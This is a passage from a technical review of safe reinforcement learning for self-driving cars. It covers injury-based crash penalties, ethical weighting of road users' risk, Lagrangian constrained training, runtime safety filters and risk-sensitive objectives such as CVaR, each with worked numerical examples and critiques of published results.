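Porav and Newman do not report the number of scenarios they tested, any repeated training runs or any measure of variation, so some of the gaps could come from chance differences between training runs. Scoring the policies with the same curves that define R₂ also favours the policy trained on R₂. A fairer test would score both policies with different injury curves.

The two penalties also differ in size. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h is 1 point under R₁ and 0.083 under R₂, and the size of a reward can affect how well a network learns. Rescaling R₂ so that both penalties had the same average would have separated the effect of size from the effect of what each penalty measures.

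### What harm-based objectives have changed since

Li and Okhrin trained a policy on 1,300 recorded Waymo scenes in the MetaDrive simulator. The policy chooses a target speed, a sideways position and how far ahead to plan, and a conventional controller carries out the plan. The ordinary reward already subtracted 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. They added an injury term based on the probability of a collision and the harm formula above. In some versions they subtracted this term from the reward, and in others they capped it.

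They tested each version on 75 scenes it had not trained on. The table gives the average estimated risk under the strictest of the three limits they tried.

| How training used the injury cost | Whose harm it counted | Risk to others | Risk to the car's occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Nobody's | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Subtracted from the reward | Occupants' | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Subtracted from the reward | Everyone's | 0.158 | 0.045 |
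| Kept below a limit | Occupants' | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Kept below a limit | Everyone's | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Even a cost that counted only harm to the occupants reduced the risk to others by more than half, since avoiding a crash protects everyone involved. Counting everyone's harm made almost no further difference when the cost was subtracted from the reward, but it reduced the risk to others at all three settings when training limited the cost instead.

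More surprisingly, the policy that counted everyone's harm was also safer for its own occupants at the two stricter limits. Li and Okhrin attribute this to cooperative driving. The policy may also have faced a stricter limit in effect, because the same numerical limit is harder to meet when the cost includes harm to more people.

In one test scene, the policy stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the version without an injury cost tried to overtake through a narrow gap. In another, the policy had the right of way but yielded to a car turning into its path, while the version without the cost crashed. Li and Okhrin do not report average speeds or how often each policy reached its destination, so slower driving could explain part of the lower risk.

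The risk estimate also leaves out some possible collisions, because it sets the collision probability to zero unless the car and the other road user overlap on their most likely paths. A cyclist who will probably ride straight on but might swerve therefore adds nothing to the cost.

Other recent work estimates harm in more detail but does not train a policy. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) cover each vehicle with overlapping circles for its front, middle and rear, and give each pair of circles its own severity. This is a measure of crash energy multiplied by a hand-set weight of 20 for a front hitting a middle, 5 for two fronts and 1 for the rest. In an example where a car drives into the side of a stationary one at 50 km/h, the estimated risk is 75% higher for an impact at the driver's door than near the rear. Each estimate takes less than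 half a millisecond, almost the same time as estimating collision probability alone.

The result is a weighted energy, not the probability of an injury, and the energy formula is only rough. For cars travelling at 15 m/s and 5 m/s, the formula rates a head-on crash 1.25 times as severe as a rear-end one before weighting. The ratio should be 4, because the energy that two vehicles absorb depends on the square of their closing speed, which is 20 m/s head-on and 10 m/s from behind. The hand-set weights raise the formula's ratio to 6.25. This work tests the estimates but not how a car that used them would drive.

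The same group's *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) does measure driving, with a planner that calculates each path by optimisation instead of learning it. The planner can minimise risk as it appears to the car, as it appears to other road users, or the average of the two, which the researchers call collective risk. The perspectives differ because a driver may not know what the car is about to do. For example, a car in another driver's blind spot may calculate that a lane change is safe, although the other driver would not expect it.

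In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising collective risk instead of only the car's own risk lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3% but raised the risk to the car by 7.5–8.7%. At a T-junction, the car typically let another vehicle pass before turning, whereas the version that minimised only its own risk turned in front of it. The average distance the car covered in the junction scenarios barely changed, at about 52 metres. Considering only other people's risk worked worst overall, because it exposed the car to much more danger without consistently protecting others better.

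These percentages are changes in the planner's own risk score, and the study does not count crashes. Other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not respond to the car. The severity formula uses the same mass term for both parties, so it does not capture the greater harm to people in the lighter vehicle.

### Whose harm counts

An estimate of harm for each person does not determine how to add up the estimates. Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles in the cost function of their planner, which, like the collective-risk planner, is not a trained policy. Rᵢ is the collision risk to person i and Hᵢ is the harm to that person if the collision happens:

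- Total harm: minimise the average of all the Rᵢ.
- Equal treatment: minimise the average difference in R between pairs of people.
- Protection of the worst-off: minimise (largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1, regardless of how likely that harm is.

Their selfish comparison planner minimises only the risk to the car's own occupants. Suppose a car with one occupant is passing a cyclist and has four possible plans. The table shows each risk as probability × harm.

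| Plan | Risk to occupant | Risk to cyclist | Average risk | Difference | Largest harm | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5% × 0.20 = 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.20 | Selfish planner |
| B | 1% × 0.20 = 0.2% | 1% × 0.40 = 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.40 | Total harm |
| C | 2% × 0.20 = 0.4% | 1% × 0.40 = 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.40 | Equal treatment |
| D | 8% × 0.05 = 0.4% | 7% × 0.10 = 0.7% | 0.55% | 0.3% | 0.10 | Protection of the worst-off |

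Equal treatment ranks C above B, although C is no safer for the cyclist and twice as risky for the occupant. D's collisions are frequent but mild, so protecting the worst-off means choosing D even though it has the highest total risk. Each principle has a drawback that the others avoid.

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough, so they add the three together. They weighted the principles equally in their tests, as Li and Okhrin did in training, but equal weights do not give the principles equal influence. In plan B, the average risk is 0.003, the difference is 0.002 and the largest harm is 0.40. The largest-harm term is 80 times the other two combined when γ is 1, and still about 13 times when γ is 3. The sum therefore mostly protects the worst-off, because the largest-harm term is the only one that leaves out the low probability of a collision.

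A further principle, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk to someone who is causing the danger. If a pedestrian steps out illegally and the planner assigns a responsibility of 0.5, a 0.4% risk to that pedestrian counts as 0.2% in the average. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that this is fair and discourages people from relying on automated cars to stop when they step in front of them. They also acknowledge that a car cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. They left this principle out of their tests because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

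Geisslinger and colleagues compared the combined planner with the selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios, looking at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The combined planner exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk, while the risk to its own occupants was similar. The crashes that occurred in the simulations supported this less clearly, since the total harm to other people was about the same with both planners. The researchers cite the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model as reasons.

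Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, objected to this use of ethical principles. According to the collective-risk study, they argued that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The study adds that the planner ignores that a crash can be more severe for one side than the other. This last criticism is overstated, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter vehicle a larger delta-v and uses a separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists. However, the planner does leave out how predictable the car is to other people.

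Geisslinger and colleagues reject the idea that a car should protect its occupants first, because doing so shifts risk to people with less protection. They note that passengers have a personal reason to want such a car, which gives manufacturers a reason to build one.

Crash records suggest that a selfish objective, one that counts only harm to a vehicle's own occupants, is far more dangerous to others in a heavy vehicle than in a light one. According to figures that Wieberneit and colleagues quote, the heaviest 1% of vehicles (around 6,800 pounds) have 4.1 deaths among their own occupants per 10,000 crashes and 37 in the other vehicle, so a selfish objective would miss 90% of the deaths. For the lightest 1% (about 2,300 pounds), the figures are 15.8 and 2.6, so it would miss only 14%.

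Designers of a rule that counts everyone still have to decide which facts about a person may affect the estimate. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age and sex, in line with ethics committees' recommendations. But age can affect how badly an impact injures someone, and the Chinese study included it in one of its injury models. A planner that leaves age out treats everyone alike in its formula but will underestimate the harm to people who are frailer than average.

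Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to public agreement and propose surveys of road users as a next step. Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on how to regulate such choices (reviewed by Hölzer, 2025, in *Enter Technico*). They argue that the public cannot avoid deciding whom self-driving cars should save.

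## Setting a limit on crash risk instead of a penalty

A crash penalty needs a size, whether it is flat or depends on injuries, and designers find out what crash rate a given size produces only after training. A constrained objective reverses the order. Designers state the limit, and training searches for a penalty that meets it:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected reward of policy π, J_C is its expected safety cost and d is the limit on that cost. If each crash adds 1 to the safety cost, a limit of 0.02 per drive allows an average of two crashes in 100 drives. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a car that is fined for each collision. Designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

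### How the penalty adjusts itself

The usual method turns the constraint into a penalty of variable size λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ, which cannot go below zero, to lower it. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step of size η against the slope gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Suppose a completed drive earns 100 points, d is 0.02, η is 1,000 and λ starts at 0.

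| Update | Crashes per drive | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1,000 × 0.08 = +80 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1,000 × 0.03 = +30 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1,000 × (−0.01) = −10 | 100 |

At first, there is no penalty for a crash. The penalty rises to 110 points while the crash rate is above the limit, then falls to 100 once the rate drops below the limit.

PPO-Lagrangian builds this into PPO by replacing the usual advantage, A_R, with A_R − λA_C, where A_C is the extra crash risk an action is likely to bring. Suppose a lane change adds 5 points of expected reward and 0.1 expected crashes. If λ is 0, the combined advantage is 5, and training makes the lane change more likely. If λ is 80, the combined advantage is 5 − 80 × 0.1 = −3, and training makes the lane change less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating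 the constraint.

### What a limit can and cannot promise

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers have no way to convert a safety requirement into the right penalty before training. Knox and colleagues' test gives the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same, but a trained policy may crash at a different rate. With a limit, designers specify the requirement directly, and an auditor can compare it with the policy's crash record. Auditing a strict limit takes a lot of driving. Showing with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less than once per 75,000 km, roughly the rate for sober 16–17-year-olds, takes about 225,000 km without a crash.

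The multiplier sets the size of the penalty but does not change how the penalty works. If λ settles at 100, the policy is optimising the same trade-off as one with a fixed penalty of 100 points. So although Li and Okhrin found that limiting an injury cost lowered risk more than subtracting it from the reward did, a larger weight on the subtracted cost might have closed the gap. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) compares a learned multiplier with several fixed ones, and the learned one had the lowest violation rate. The controller still broke its temperature limits early in training, before the multipliers had grown.

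A constrained objective does not reward a policy for being safer than the limit requires. The limit also applies only to the average. With a limit of 25 units of damage per drive, a policy that does no damage in 99 drives and 2,000 units in the hundredth meets the limit, because its average is 20. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze with a short route that is safer on average but occasionally exceeds the limit by a wide margin. A policy based only on averages took that route. Constraints on the worst outcomes address this problem.

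The average also covers only the simulator's traffic, so a policy that meets its limit there can exceed it among real drivers. Crashes also occur in the simulator during training. Ray and colleagues note that standard trial-and-error methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

### How often the algorithms met their limits

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, an algorithm designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. It searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the limit. The theory bounds how far one update can exceed the limit, but the version with the full guarantee makes updates too small to be practical, so CPO approximates it. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) points out that, because of the resulting errors,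 CPO needs extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps do not always work.

Ray and colleagues compared the algorithms in Safety Gym, where simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The limit was 25 time steps with an unsafe contact per run of 1,000 steps. The table shows averages over 18 tasks, scaled so that plain PPO, which ignores unsafe contacts, is 100.

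| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| CPO | 78 | 59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24 | 2.6 |

CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task. PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting it but lost three-quarters of the reward. Part of that loss came from a four-legged robot that earned almost no reward under the constraint, while the two simpler robots kept about 36% of theirs.

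PPO-Lagrangian can end training with an average near the limit after long periods above it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, found that it exceeded its limit for 68% of training on one robot task and 81% on another. They trace this to the update rule, which makes λ a running total of past violations. In the worked example, λ keeps rising until the crash rate falls below the limit, so the penalty is highest when the crash rate no longer needs to fall. The policy can then become too cautious, after which λ falls and crashes rise again.

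*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) damps these swings by adding two terms, one for how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and one for how fast it is changing. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this lowered the two figures to 62% and 72%. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which also tightens the limit gradually, lowered them to 42% and 47%, although results varied widely between runs. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), giving each state its own multiplier can make the swings worse, because a network that predicts the multipliers may penalise safe states near a hazard.

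The newest comparison, in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses HASARD, a benchmark with 18 settings in which policies act on first-person camera images. PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost within the limit in 3 settings. It exceeded the limit by less than 15% in 14 others, and its cost was nearly double the limit in the remaining one. Stooke and colleagues' version stayed within the limit in 9 settings and exceeded it by no more than 5% in the rest. Yu and colleagues' method stayed within the limit in all 18. It can raise the penalty before the average cost reaches the limit, which leaves a margin for error. On two simulated running tasks, it still exceeded the limit in 7% and 13% of training updates, compared with 39% and 42% for PPO-Lagrangian.

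### Competing limits at an intersection

Driving often involves conflicting limits. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to cross one CARLA intersection with a cyclist who may run the red light, a car following one metre behind and another alongside that can change lanes. Braking for the cyclist makes a collision from behind more likely. If braking lowers the expected cyclist cost by 0.1 and raises the expected rear cost by 0.1, and both multipliers are equal, the effects cancel and the constraints give the policy no guidance on whether to brake.

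BAP-SRL multiplies each penalty by a further weight between 0 and 1:

wₖ = σ(ln λₖ + ρₖ + 3Δₖ)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the weight between 0 and 1. Δₖ measures how much the current action adds to risk k, and ρₖ is a hand-set priority: 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for the car alongside and −2 for the car behind. If every multiplier is 1 and every Δ is 0, the weights are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.12, so the cyclist counts about four times as much as the car behind. If an action raises Δ for the car behind to 1, the weight for that car rises to 0.73.

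The baselines include CPO, ordinary PPO-Lagrangian and two variants that combine the constraints differently, CRPO and GradS. GradS discards redundant constraint gradients and follows a randomly chosen direction that does not conflict with the others.

| Algorithm | Drives with a collision (%) | With the cyclist (%) | With the car behind (%) | With the car alongside (%) | Mean speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
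| PPO, no constraints | 44.0 | 36.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 14.2 |
| CPO | 34.3 | 21.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.0 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with CRPO | 16.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with GradS | 46.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 16.0 | 12.8 |
| BAP-SRL | 9.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 13.3 |

BAP-SRL had the lowest collision rate, at 9%, without driving especially slowly, though its ride was the jerkiest. With about 100 test drives per policy, chance would rarely produce the gap between BAP-SRL and PPO-Lagrangian, which had a rate of 23%, but it could explain the gap between BAP-SRL and CRPO, at 16.5%. Much of the gain depends on the hand-set priorities. When Lian and colleagues gave all three hazards the same priority, the collision rate doubled to 18%, and collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9%.

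The best policy still exceeded its limits. Each collision counted as 50 toward a limit of 0.1 for each hazard, which, ignoring discounting, allows a collision with each hazard in 0.2% of drives. The measured rates were 10 to 20 times as high. The reward also subtracted 100 points for a collision and a further amount for estimated risk, so the constraints were not the only protection.

### Rare crashes and stand-in costs

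Strict crash limits are hard to train with because crashes become rare as the policy improves. Lian and colleagues' policies trained for 20 rounds, with one update to the multiplier λ in each, which may have been too few. A round of 200,000 steps at 20 steps a second contains roughly 600 drives of 17 seconds. A policy at the 0.2% limit would average 1.2 crashes with each hazard per round. For any one hazard, about 30% of rounds would have no crashes and about 34% would have two or more by chance, so λ would keep moving even if the policy stayed the same.

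A crash cost also arrives long after the decision that caused it. In *CIMRL*, Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024) explain that learning from one step at a time spreads this delayed signal slowly and inaccurately. At two decisions a second, information about a crash needs ten updates to reach a decision made five seconds earlier. Their system, developed at the self-driving company Nuro, carries the cost back over many steps at once.

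Another remedy is a dense cost, which gives a signal at every dangerous moment instead of only at a crash. Lian and colleagues added one for each hazard:

cost = 5 × (1 − TTC/1.5)² × Δv

The cost applies when the time to collision (TTC) is below 1.5 seconds, and Δv is how much the car's velocity would change in the collision. With a TTC of 0.75 seconds and a Δv of 4 m/s, the cost for that step is 5.

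Lian and colleagues report that GradS reduced the dense cost during training, but its policy crashed in 46% of drives. One possible reason is that the cost adds up over time, so a brief, dangerous maneuver can accumulate less than a slow, safer one. At 20 steps a second, a car that yields slowly for two seconds at a cost of 1 per step accumulates 40. A car that cuts across in half a second at a cost of 3 per step accumulates 30, although it comes closer to a crash. Like Li and Okhrin's risk estimate, the formula also ignores less likely movements, such as a waiting pedestrian stepping out. Meeting a limit on the dense cost therefore doesn't show that a policy meets the limit on crashes.

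### Checking each decision on the road

A training constraint influences the policy only during training. The multiplier and BAP-SRL's weights are not used when the car drives, and nothing stops the policy from choosing a dangerous action. A runtime filter leaves the policy unchanged but checks each action before the car carries it out and substitutes a safer one if necessary.

Suppose a car approaches a stopped truck at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. The truck is 20 metres away, and the policy's next action would keep the car at that speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave 18.5 metres, too little to stop in, so the filter brakes immediately. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 28 metres and hits the truck even if the filter brakes immediately. Lian and colleagues note that some filters offer mathematically verifiable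 guarantees but often rely on prior knowledge of the environment or many situation-specific rules. McCarthy and colleagues note that filters can also make a policy too conservative while it is learning.

CIMRL combines a trained policy with a learned filter. An imitation model, sometimes supplemented by hand-designed backup plans, proposes several paths, and two critics estimate each path's reward and risk. If any paths fall below a fixed risk threshold, one policy chooses among them, favoring high reward. If none do, a recovery policy chooses, favoring low risk. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the system would reject overtaking (reward 10, risk 0.3) and prefer following (reward 6, risk 0.05) to stopping (reward 1, risk 0.02). Training also reduces the estimated reward of risky paths to avoid abrupt switches near the threshold.

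This method checks every decision, whereas an ordinary constraint limits only the average risk across drives. But the check depends on the risk critic's accuracy, and Qu and colleagues' crash predictor missed most of their planner's crashes.

In Waymax, the simulator built on Waymo's recordings, CIMRL collided in 16.8% of scenarios, compared with 41.3% for the imitation model alone and 18.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. CIMRL left the road more often than the imitation model (21.7% against 14.2%). The imitation model was a weak baseline, since it drifted an average of 30 metres from the recorded path. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved most of the same reduction in collisions, so little of it can be due to the risk threshold.

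Booher and colleagues also tested CIMRL on 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's own data, replayed in simulation with traffic that could not react. They score the imitation policy at 100% for both collisions and getting stuck, which suggests the figures are relative to that policy. If so, CIMRL had 18% fewer collisions and got stuck 45% less often. Adding the backup plans cut stuck cases by 83% but collisions by only 12%. Nuro then ran policies trained with CIMRL on public roads, but Booher and colleagues report no crash rate there.

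## Optimising for the worst outcomes

Expected-cost constraints and fixed crash penalties both work with averages, so they can permit a policy that occasionally causes a disaster if enough uneventful drives offset it. Suppose a car can either pull out in front of traffic, which incurs a 100-point penalty one time in 100 and otherwise none, or wait, which always incurs a 2-point penalty. Pulling out has an average penalty of 1 point, so it minimises an objective based on averages. A risk-sensitive objective also depends on how the penalties are distributed, so waiting can minimise it instead.

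### Mean-variance, entropic risk and CVaR

Mean-variance comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz used it in 1952 to choose investments. It adds a multiple c of the variance to the average cost X:

mean-variance = E[X] + c · Var[X]

Pulling out has a variance of 99. With c at 0.05 it scores 1 + 4.95 = 5.95, so waiting is better.

Entropic risk comes from control theory. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced it to sequential decisions in 1972, by giving the decision-maker an exponential utility function:

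entropic risk = (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)]

The exponential makes large costs dominate, and a larger β strengthens the effect. With β at 0.1, the entropic risk of pulling out is 10 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰), or about 54. When β and the costs are small, entropic risk is close to mean-variance with c = β/2. Here the possible cost is so large that entropic risk is about nine times the mean-variance value.

CVaR also comes from finance. It is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 5%, the worst five drives in 100 include one that costs 100 and four that cost nothing, so CVaR is 20. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that it is also the solution of a simple minimisation:

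CVaR = minᵥ { v + E[max(0, X − v)] / α }

The best v for pulling out is 0, which gives 1/0.05 = 20. This v is the value at risk, the cost at which the worst 5% of outcomes begin. Value at risk alone would not reflect the disaster at all.

| Measure | Pull out | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Value at risk, α = 5% | 0 | 2 |
| Mean-variance, c = 0.05 | 5.95 | 2 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 20 | 2 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 54 | 2 |

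### Coherence, and plans that change midway

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four requirements for a sensible risk measure, and called a measure that meets them coherent. If one financial position always loses at least as much as another, its risk must be at least as high. Adding a fixed loss must raise the risk by that amount. Doubling every loss must double the risk. The risk of two positions together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

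CVaR meets all four. Mean-variance fails the first because it penalises better-than-expected outcomes as well as worse ones. With c at 0.05, a plan that always costs 100 scores 100, while a plan that costs 100 half the time and otherwise nothing scores 50 + 125 = 175, even though it never costs more. Entropic risk fails the third. If the disaster costs 200 instead of 100, the entropic risk rises from 54 to 154 rather than doubling to 108, so changing the units of the reward without adjusting β can change which plan is best.

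Even a coherent risk measure can make a car abandon its own plan. Suppose a drive has a 3% chance of an unavoidable delay that costs 50. Without the delay, the car reaches a junction, where it can pull out with a 1% chance of losing 100, or take a detour that always costs 30. Before the drive, CVaR at 5% is 42 for the plan with the detour and 49.4 for the plan to pull out, so the car plans the detour. If it reaches the junction without a delay and recalculates, pulling out has a CVaR of 20 and the detour 30, so it pulls out. The choice changes because possible delays fill three-fifths of the worst 5% at the start, so only about the worst 2% of junction outcomes count, whereas the calculation at the junction includes the worst 5% of them.

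*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) describes an alternative that avoids such reversals by applying the risk measure again at every step to the return still to come. This can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a crash with a loss of 100 happens only if two separate 1-in-100 events occur in a row. The CVaR over the whole drive is 0.2, but applying CVaR at each step gives 20 after the first event and 4 before it, which is twenty times the whole-drive value. However, a measure of the whole drive may let a car enter very dangerous states as long as the total risk stays acceptable.

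### Training the lower tail

An ordinary critic learns only the average return, but optimising CVaR also requires an estimate of the worst part of the return distribution. A distributional critic provides this by learning the distribution as a set of quantiles. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use 32 quantiles to train a policy that crosses simulated intersections without traffic lights.

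For the quantile at fraction τ, the loss is essentially

|τ − 1[δ < 0]| · |δ|

where δ is the target return minus the predicted quantile, and 1[δ < 0] is 1 if the return falls short of the prediction and 0 otherwise. For τ = 0.05, a return 10 points below the prediction gives a loss of 9.5, and one 10 points above gives 0.5. The prediction therefore settles where 5% of returns lie below it. Training calculates the target return as it does for an ordinary critic.

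The policy then shifts towards actions whose lowest quantiles have a high average. Li and colleagues set α to 25%, so the lowest 8 of the 32 quantiles count. Here is a smaller case with eight quantiles, of which the lowest two count:

| Action | Predicted quantiles of the return | Mean | CVaR, α = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out | −50, 10, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60 | 32.5 | −20 |
| Wait | 20, 22, 25, 27, 28, 30, 32, 32 | 27 | 21 |

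An ordinary policy update would make pulling out more likely, but the CVaR update makes waiting more likely, and would do so even if every good outcome of pulling out were twice as good.

### Discarded data and blindness to success

The tail contains little data. At α = 5%, the simplest methods, which have no distributional critic, learn from only five drives in a batch of 100. Mortensen and Talebi prove that for CVaR applied at every step, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/α². Lowering α from 25% to 5% therefore takes about 25 times as much data in the worst case. Their results also imply that no fixed number of samples is enough to optimise for the worst possible outcome, since it may be too rare to appear in the samples.

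Training on only the worst outcomes can also prevent an untrained policy from learning from its successes. Suppose the policy crashes in 20 of 100 drives and training uses only the worst five. Those five are all crashes, so training discards the 80 successful drives. If the policy starts to succeed more often but still crashes in at least five drives, its score doesn't improve. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) named this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* and proved that under certain conditions it traps training at a poor policy.

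One remedy separates the choice of situations from the choice of drives to learn from. Training starts with α near 100%, so that the policy also learns from successful drives, and gradually lowers it to the intended value. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions lead to bad outcomes and presents them more often. The policy is trained on dangerous conditions from the beginning, but it can still learn from the drives that handled them well.

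### When a crash is rarer than the tail

Suppose a policy crashes with probability p, a crash costs C, and every other outcome costs nothing. If p is smaller than α, the worst fraction α contains every crash plus some harmless drives, and

CVaR = [p · C + (α − p) · 0] / α = pC/α

For a policy that crashes in less than a fraction α of drives, CVaR is the expected crash cost multiplied by 1/α. At α = 5%, this factor is 20 for every such policy, so CVaR ranks these policies exactly as the average cost does.

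CVaR changed the decision in the opening example only because waiting also carries a penalty. It raised the penalty for pulling out from 1 to 20 points and left the penalty for waiting at 2. Keeping the average as the objective and raising the penalty for a crash from 100 to 2,000 points would have had the same effect. For rare crashes of equal severity, choosing α is partly another way of choosing the size of the crash penalty.

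The fraction of real trips that end in a crash is far smaller than any α in these studies. At the sober teenagers' rate of one crash per 75,000 km, a 10 km trip ends in a crash one time in 7,500. The worst 5% of 7,500 trips is 375 trips, and 374 of them are crash-free trips that were slow or uncomfortable. So unless the crash penalty is large, a policy can improve its CVaR by hurrying through heavy traffic.

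Focusing on crashes alone would require an α of about 1 in 7,500. Collecting 100 trips from that tail would take 7.5 million km of driving, which is little for a self-play simulator like GIGAFLOW but a lot on real roads. If every crash has the same cost C, any policy that crashes more often than α also has a CVaR of exactly C, so halving its crash rate may not improve its CVaR. A very small α makes more sense when the cost depends on injuries, because the objective then focuses on the most severe crashes.

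All of this applies to whole drives, but a critic estimates the tail from each state. Just after a pedestrian steps out, the chance of a crash may be 40%, and swerving might cut it to 10%. Both are above 5%, so at α = 5% the CVaR of a flat crash penalty is the full penalty either way, and the objective gives the policy no reason to swerve.

### Limiting the worst costs

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) maximises reward while keeping the CVaR of the safety cost, instead of its average, below a limit. McCarthy and colleagues tested it in their maze, where the limit is 5 and α is 5%. The short route has a safety cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The long route always has a safety cost of 4.

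When a guard appears 15% of the time, the short route has an average cost of 4.7, which meets the limit, but a cost of 20 in the worst 5% of cases. WCSAC learned the long route in 6 of 10 training runs, and in only 3 of 10 when the guard appeared 10% of the time. When it failed, it could take neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long route and so explored that route too little.

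Their method, ORAC, is deliberately optimistic while exploring. It uses several critics and tries actions that look good under the highest plausible reward and the lowest plausible cost. It learned the long route in 10 of 10 runs with the more frequent guard and 8 of 10 with the rarer one. The optimism affects only exploration, and the final policy still has to limit its worst costs.

They also tested WCSAC on two Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which a simulated robot reaches goals or presses buttons. Each unsafe contact or wrong button press counts as one violation, and the limit is 10 per run.

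| Task | What the limit applied to | Reward | Average cost | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Goal | Worst half | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Goal | Worst quarter | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Button | Average | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Button | Worst half | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Button | Worst quarter | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |

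Limiting the cost of the worst quarter of outcomes cut that cost by about two-thirds on both tasks. It lowered the reward by 9% on the easier task and 31% on the harder one, where some obstacles move. The comparison somewhat overstates WCSAC's advantage, because the policy with an average limit exceeded that limit by 55% on one task and 97% on the other. A policy that had met the limit would also have had lower costs in its worst outcomes. WCSAC met its own limit in only one of the four cases, though it came much closer than the other policy did.

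### Crossing intersections

Li and colleagues trained their policy with a penalty of 50 points for a collision, a reward of 50 for arriving, and smaller terms for progress, smoothness and distance from other vehicles. They tested it on a mixture of routes through the intersection, and on left turns across denser traffic than in training. A violation is a collision or a broken traffic rule that ends the drive.

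Some versions also have a runtime filter. The full system has five critics, and its filter becomes stricter when they disagree or when their predicted worst outcomes vary widely.

| Policy | Mixed routes: violations (%) | Arrived (%) | Speed (m/s) | Dense left turns: violations (%) | Arrived (%) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic | 21.1 | 75.4 | 8.5 | 35.3 | 61.3 | 8.7 |
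| Quantile critic, average return | 14.6 | 80.8 | 8.3 | 21.6 | 71.3 | 7.7 |
| Five quantile critics, CVaR | 10.1 | 89.4 | 7.8 | 15.5 | 83.3 | 7.5 |
| The same with a fixed filter | 4.6 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| The same with an adaptive filter | 4.5 | 92.3 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 86.3 | 6.7 |

CVaR training alone, without a filter, reduced violations by about 30% in both tests compared with a quantile critic that maximises the average return, and the car drove only slightly slower. More drives reached their destination, so the policy did not avoid violations by standing still.

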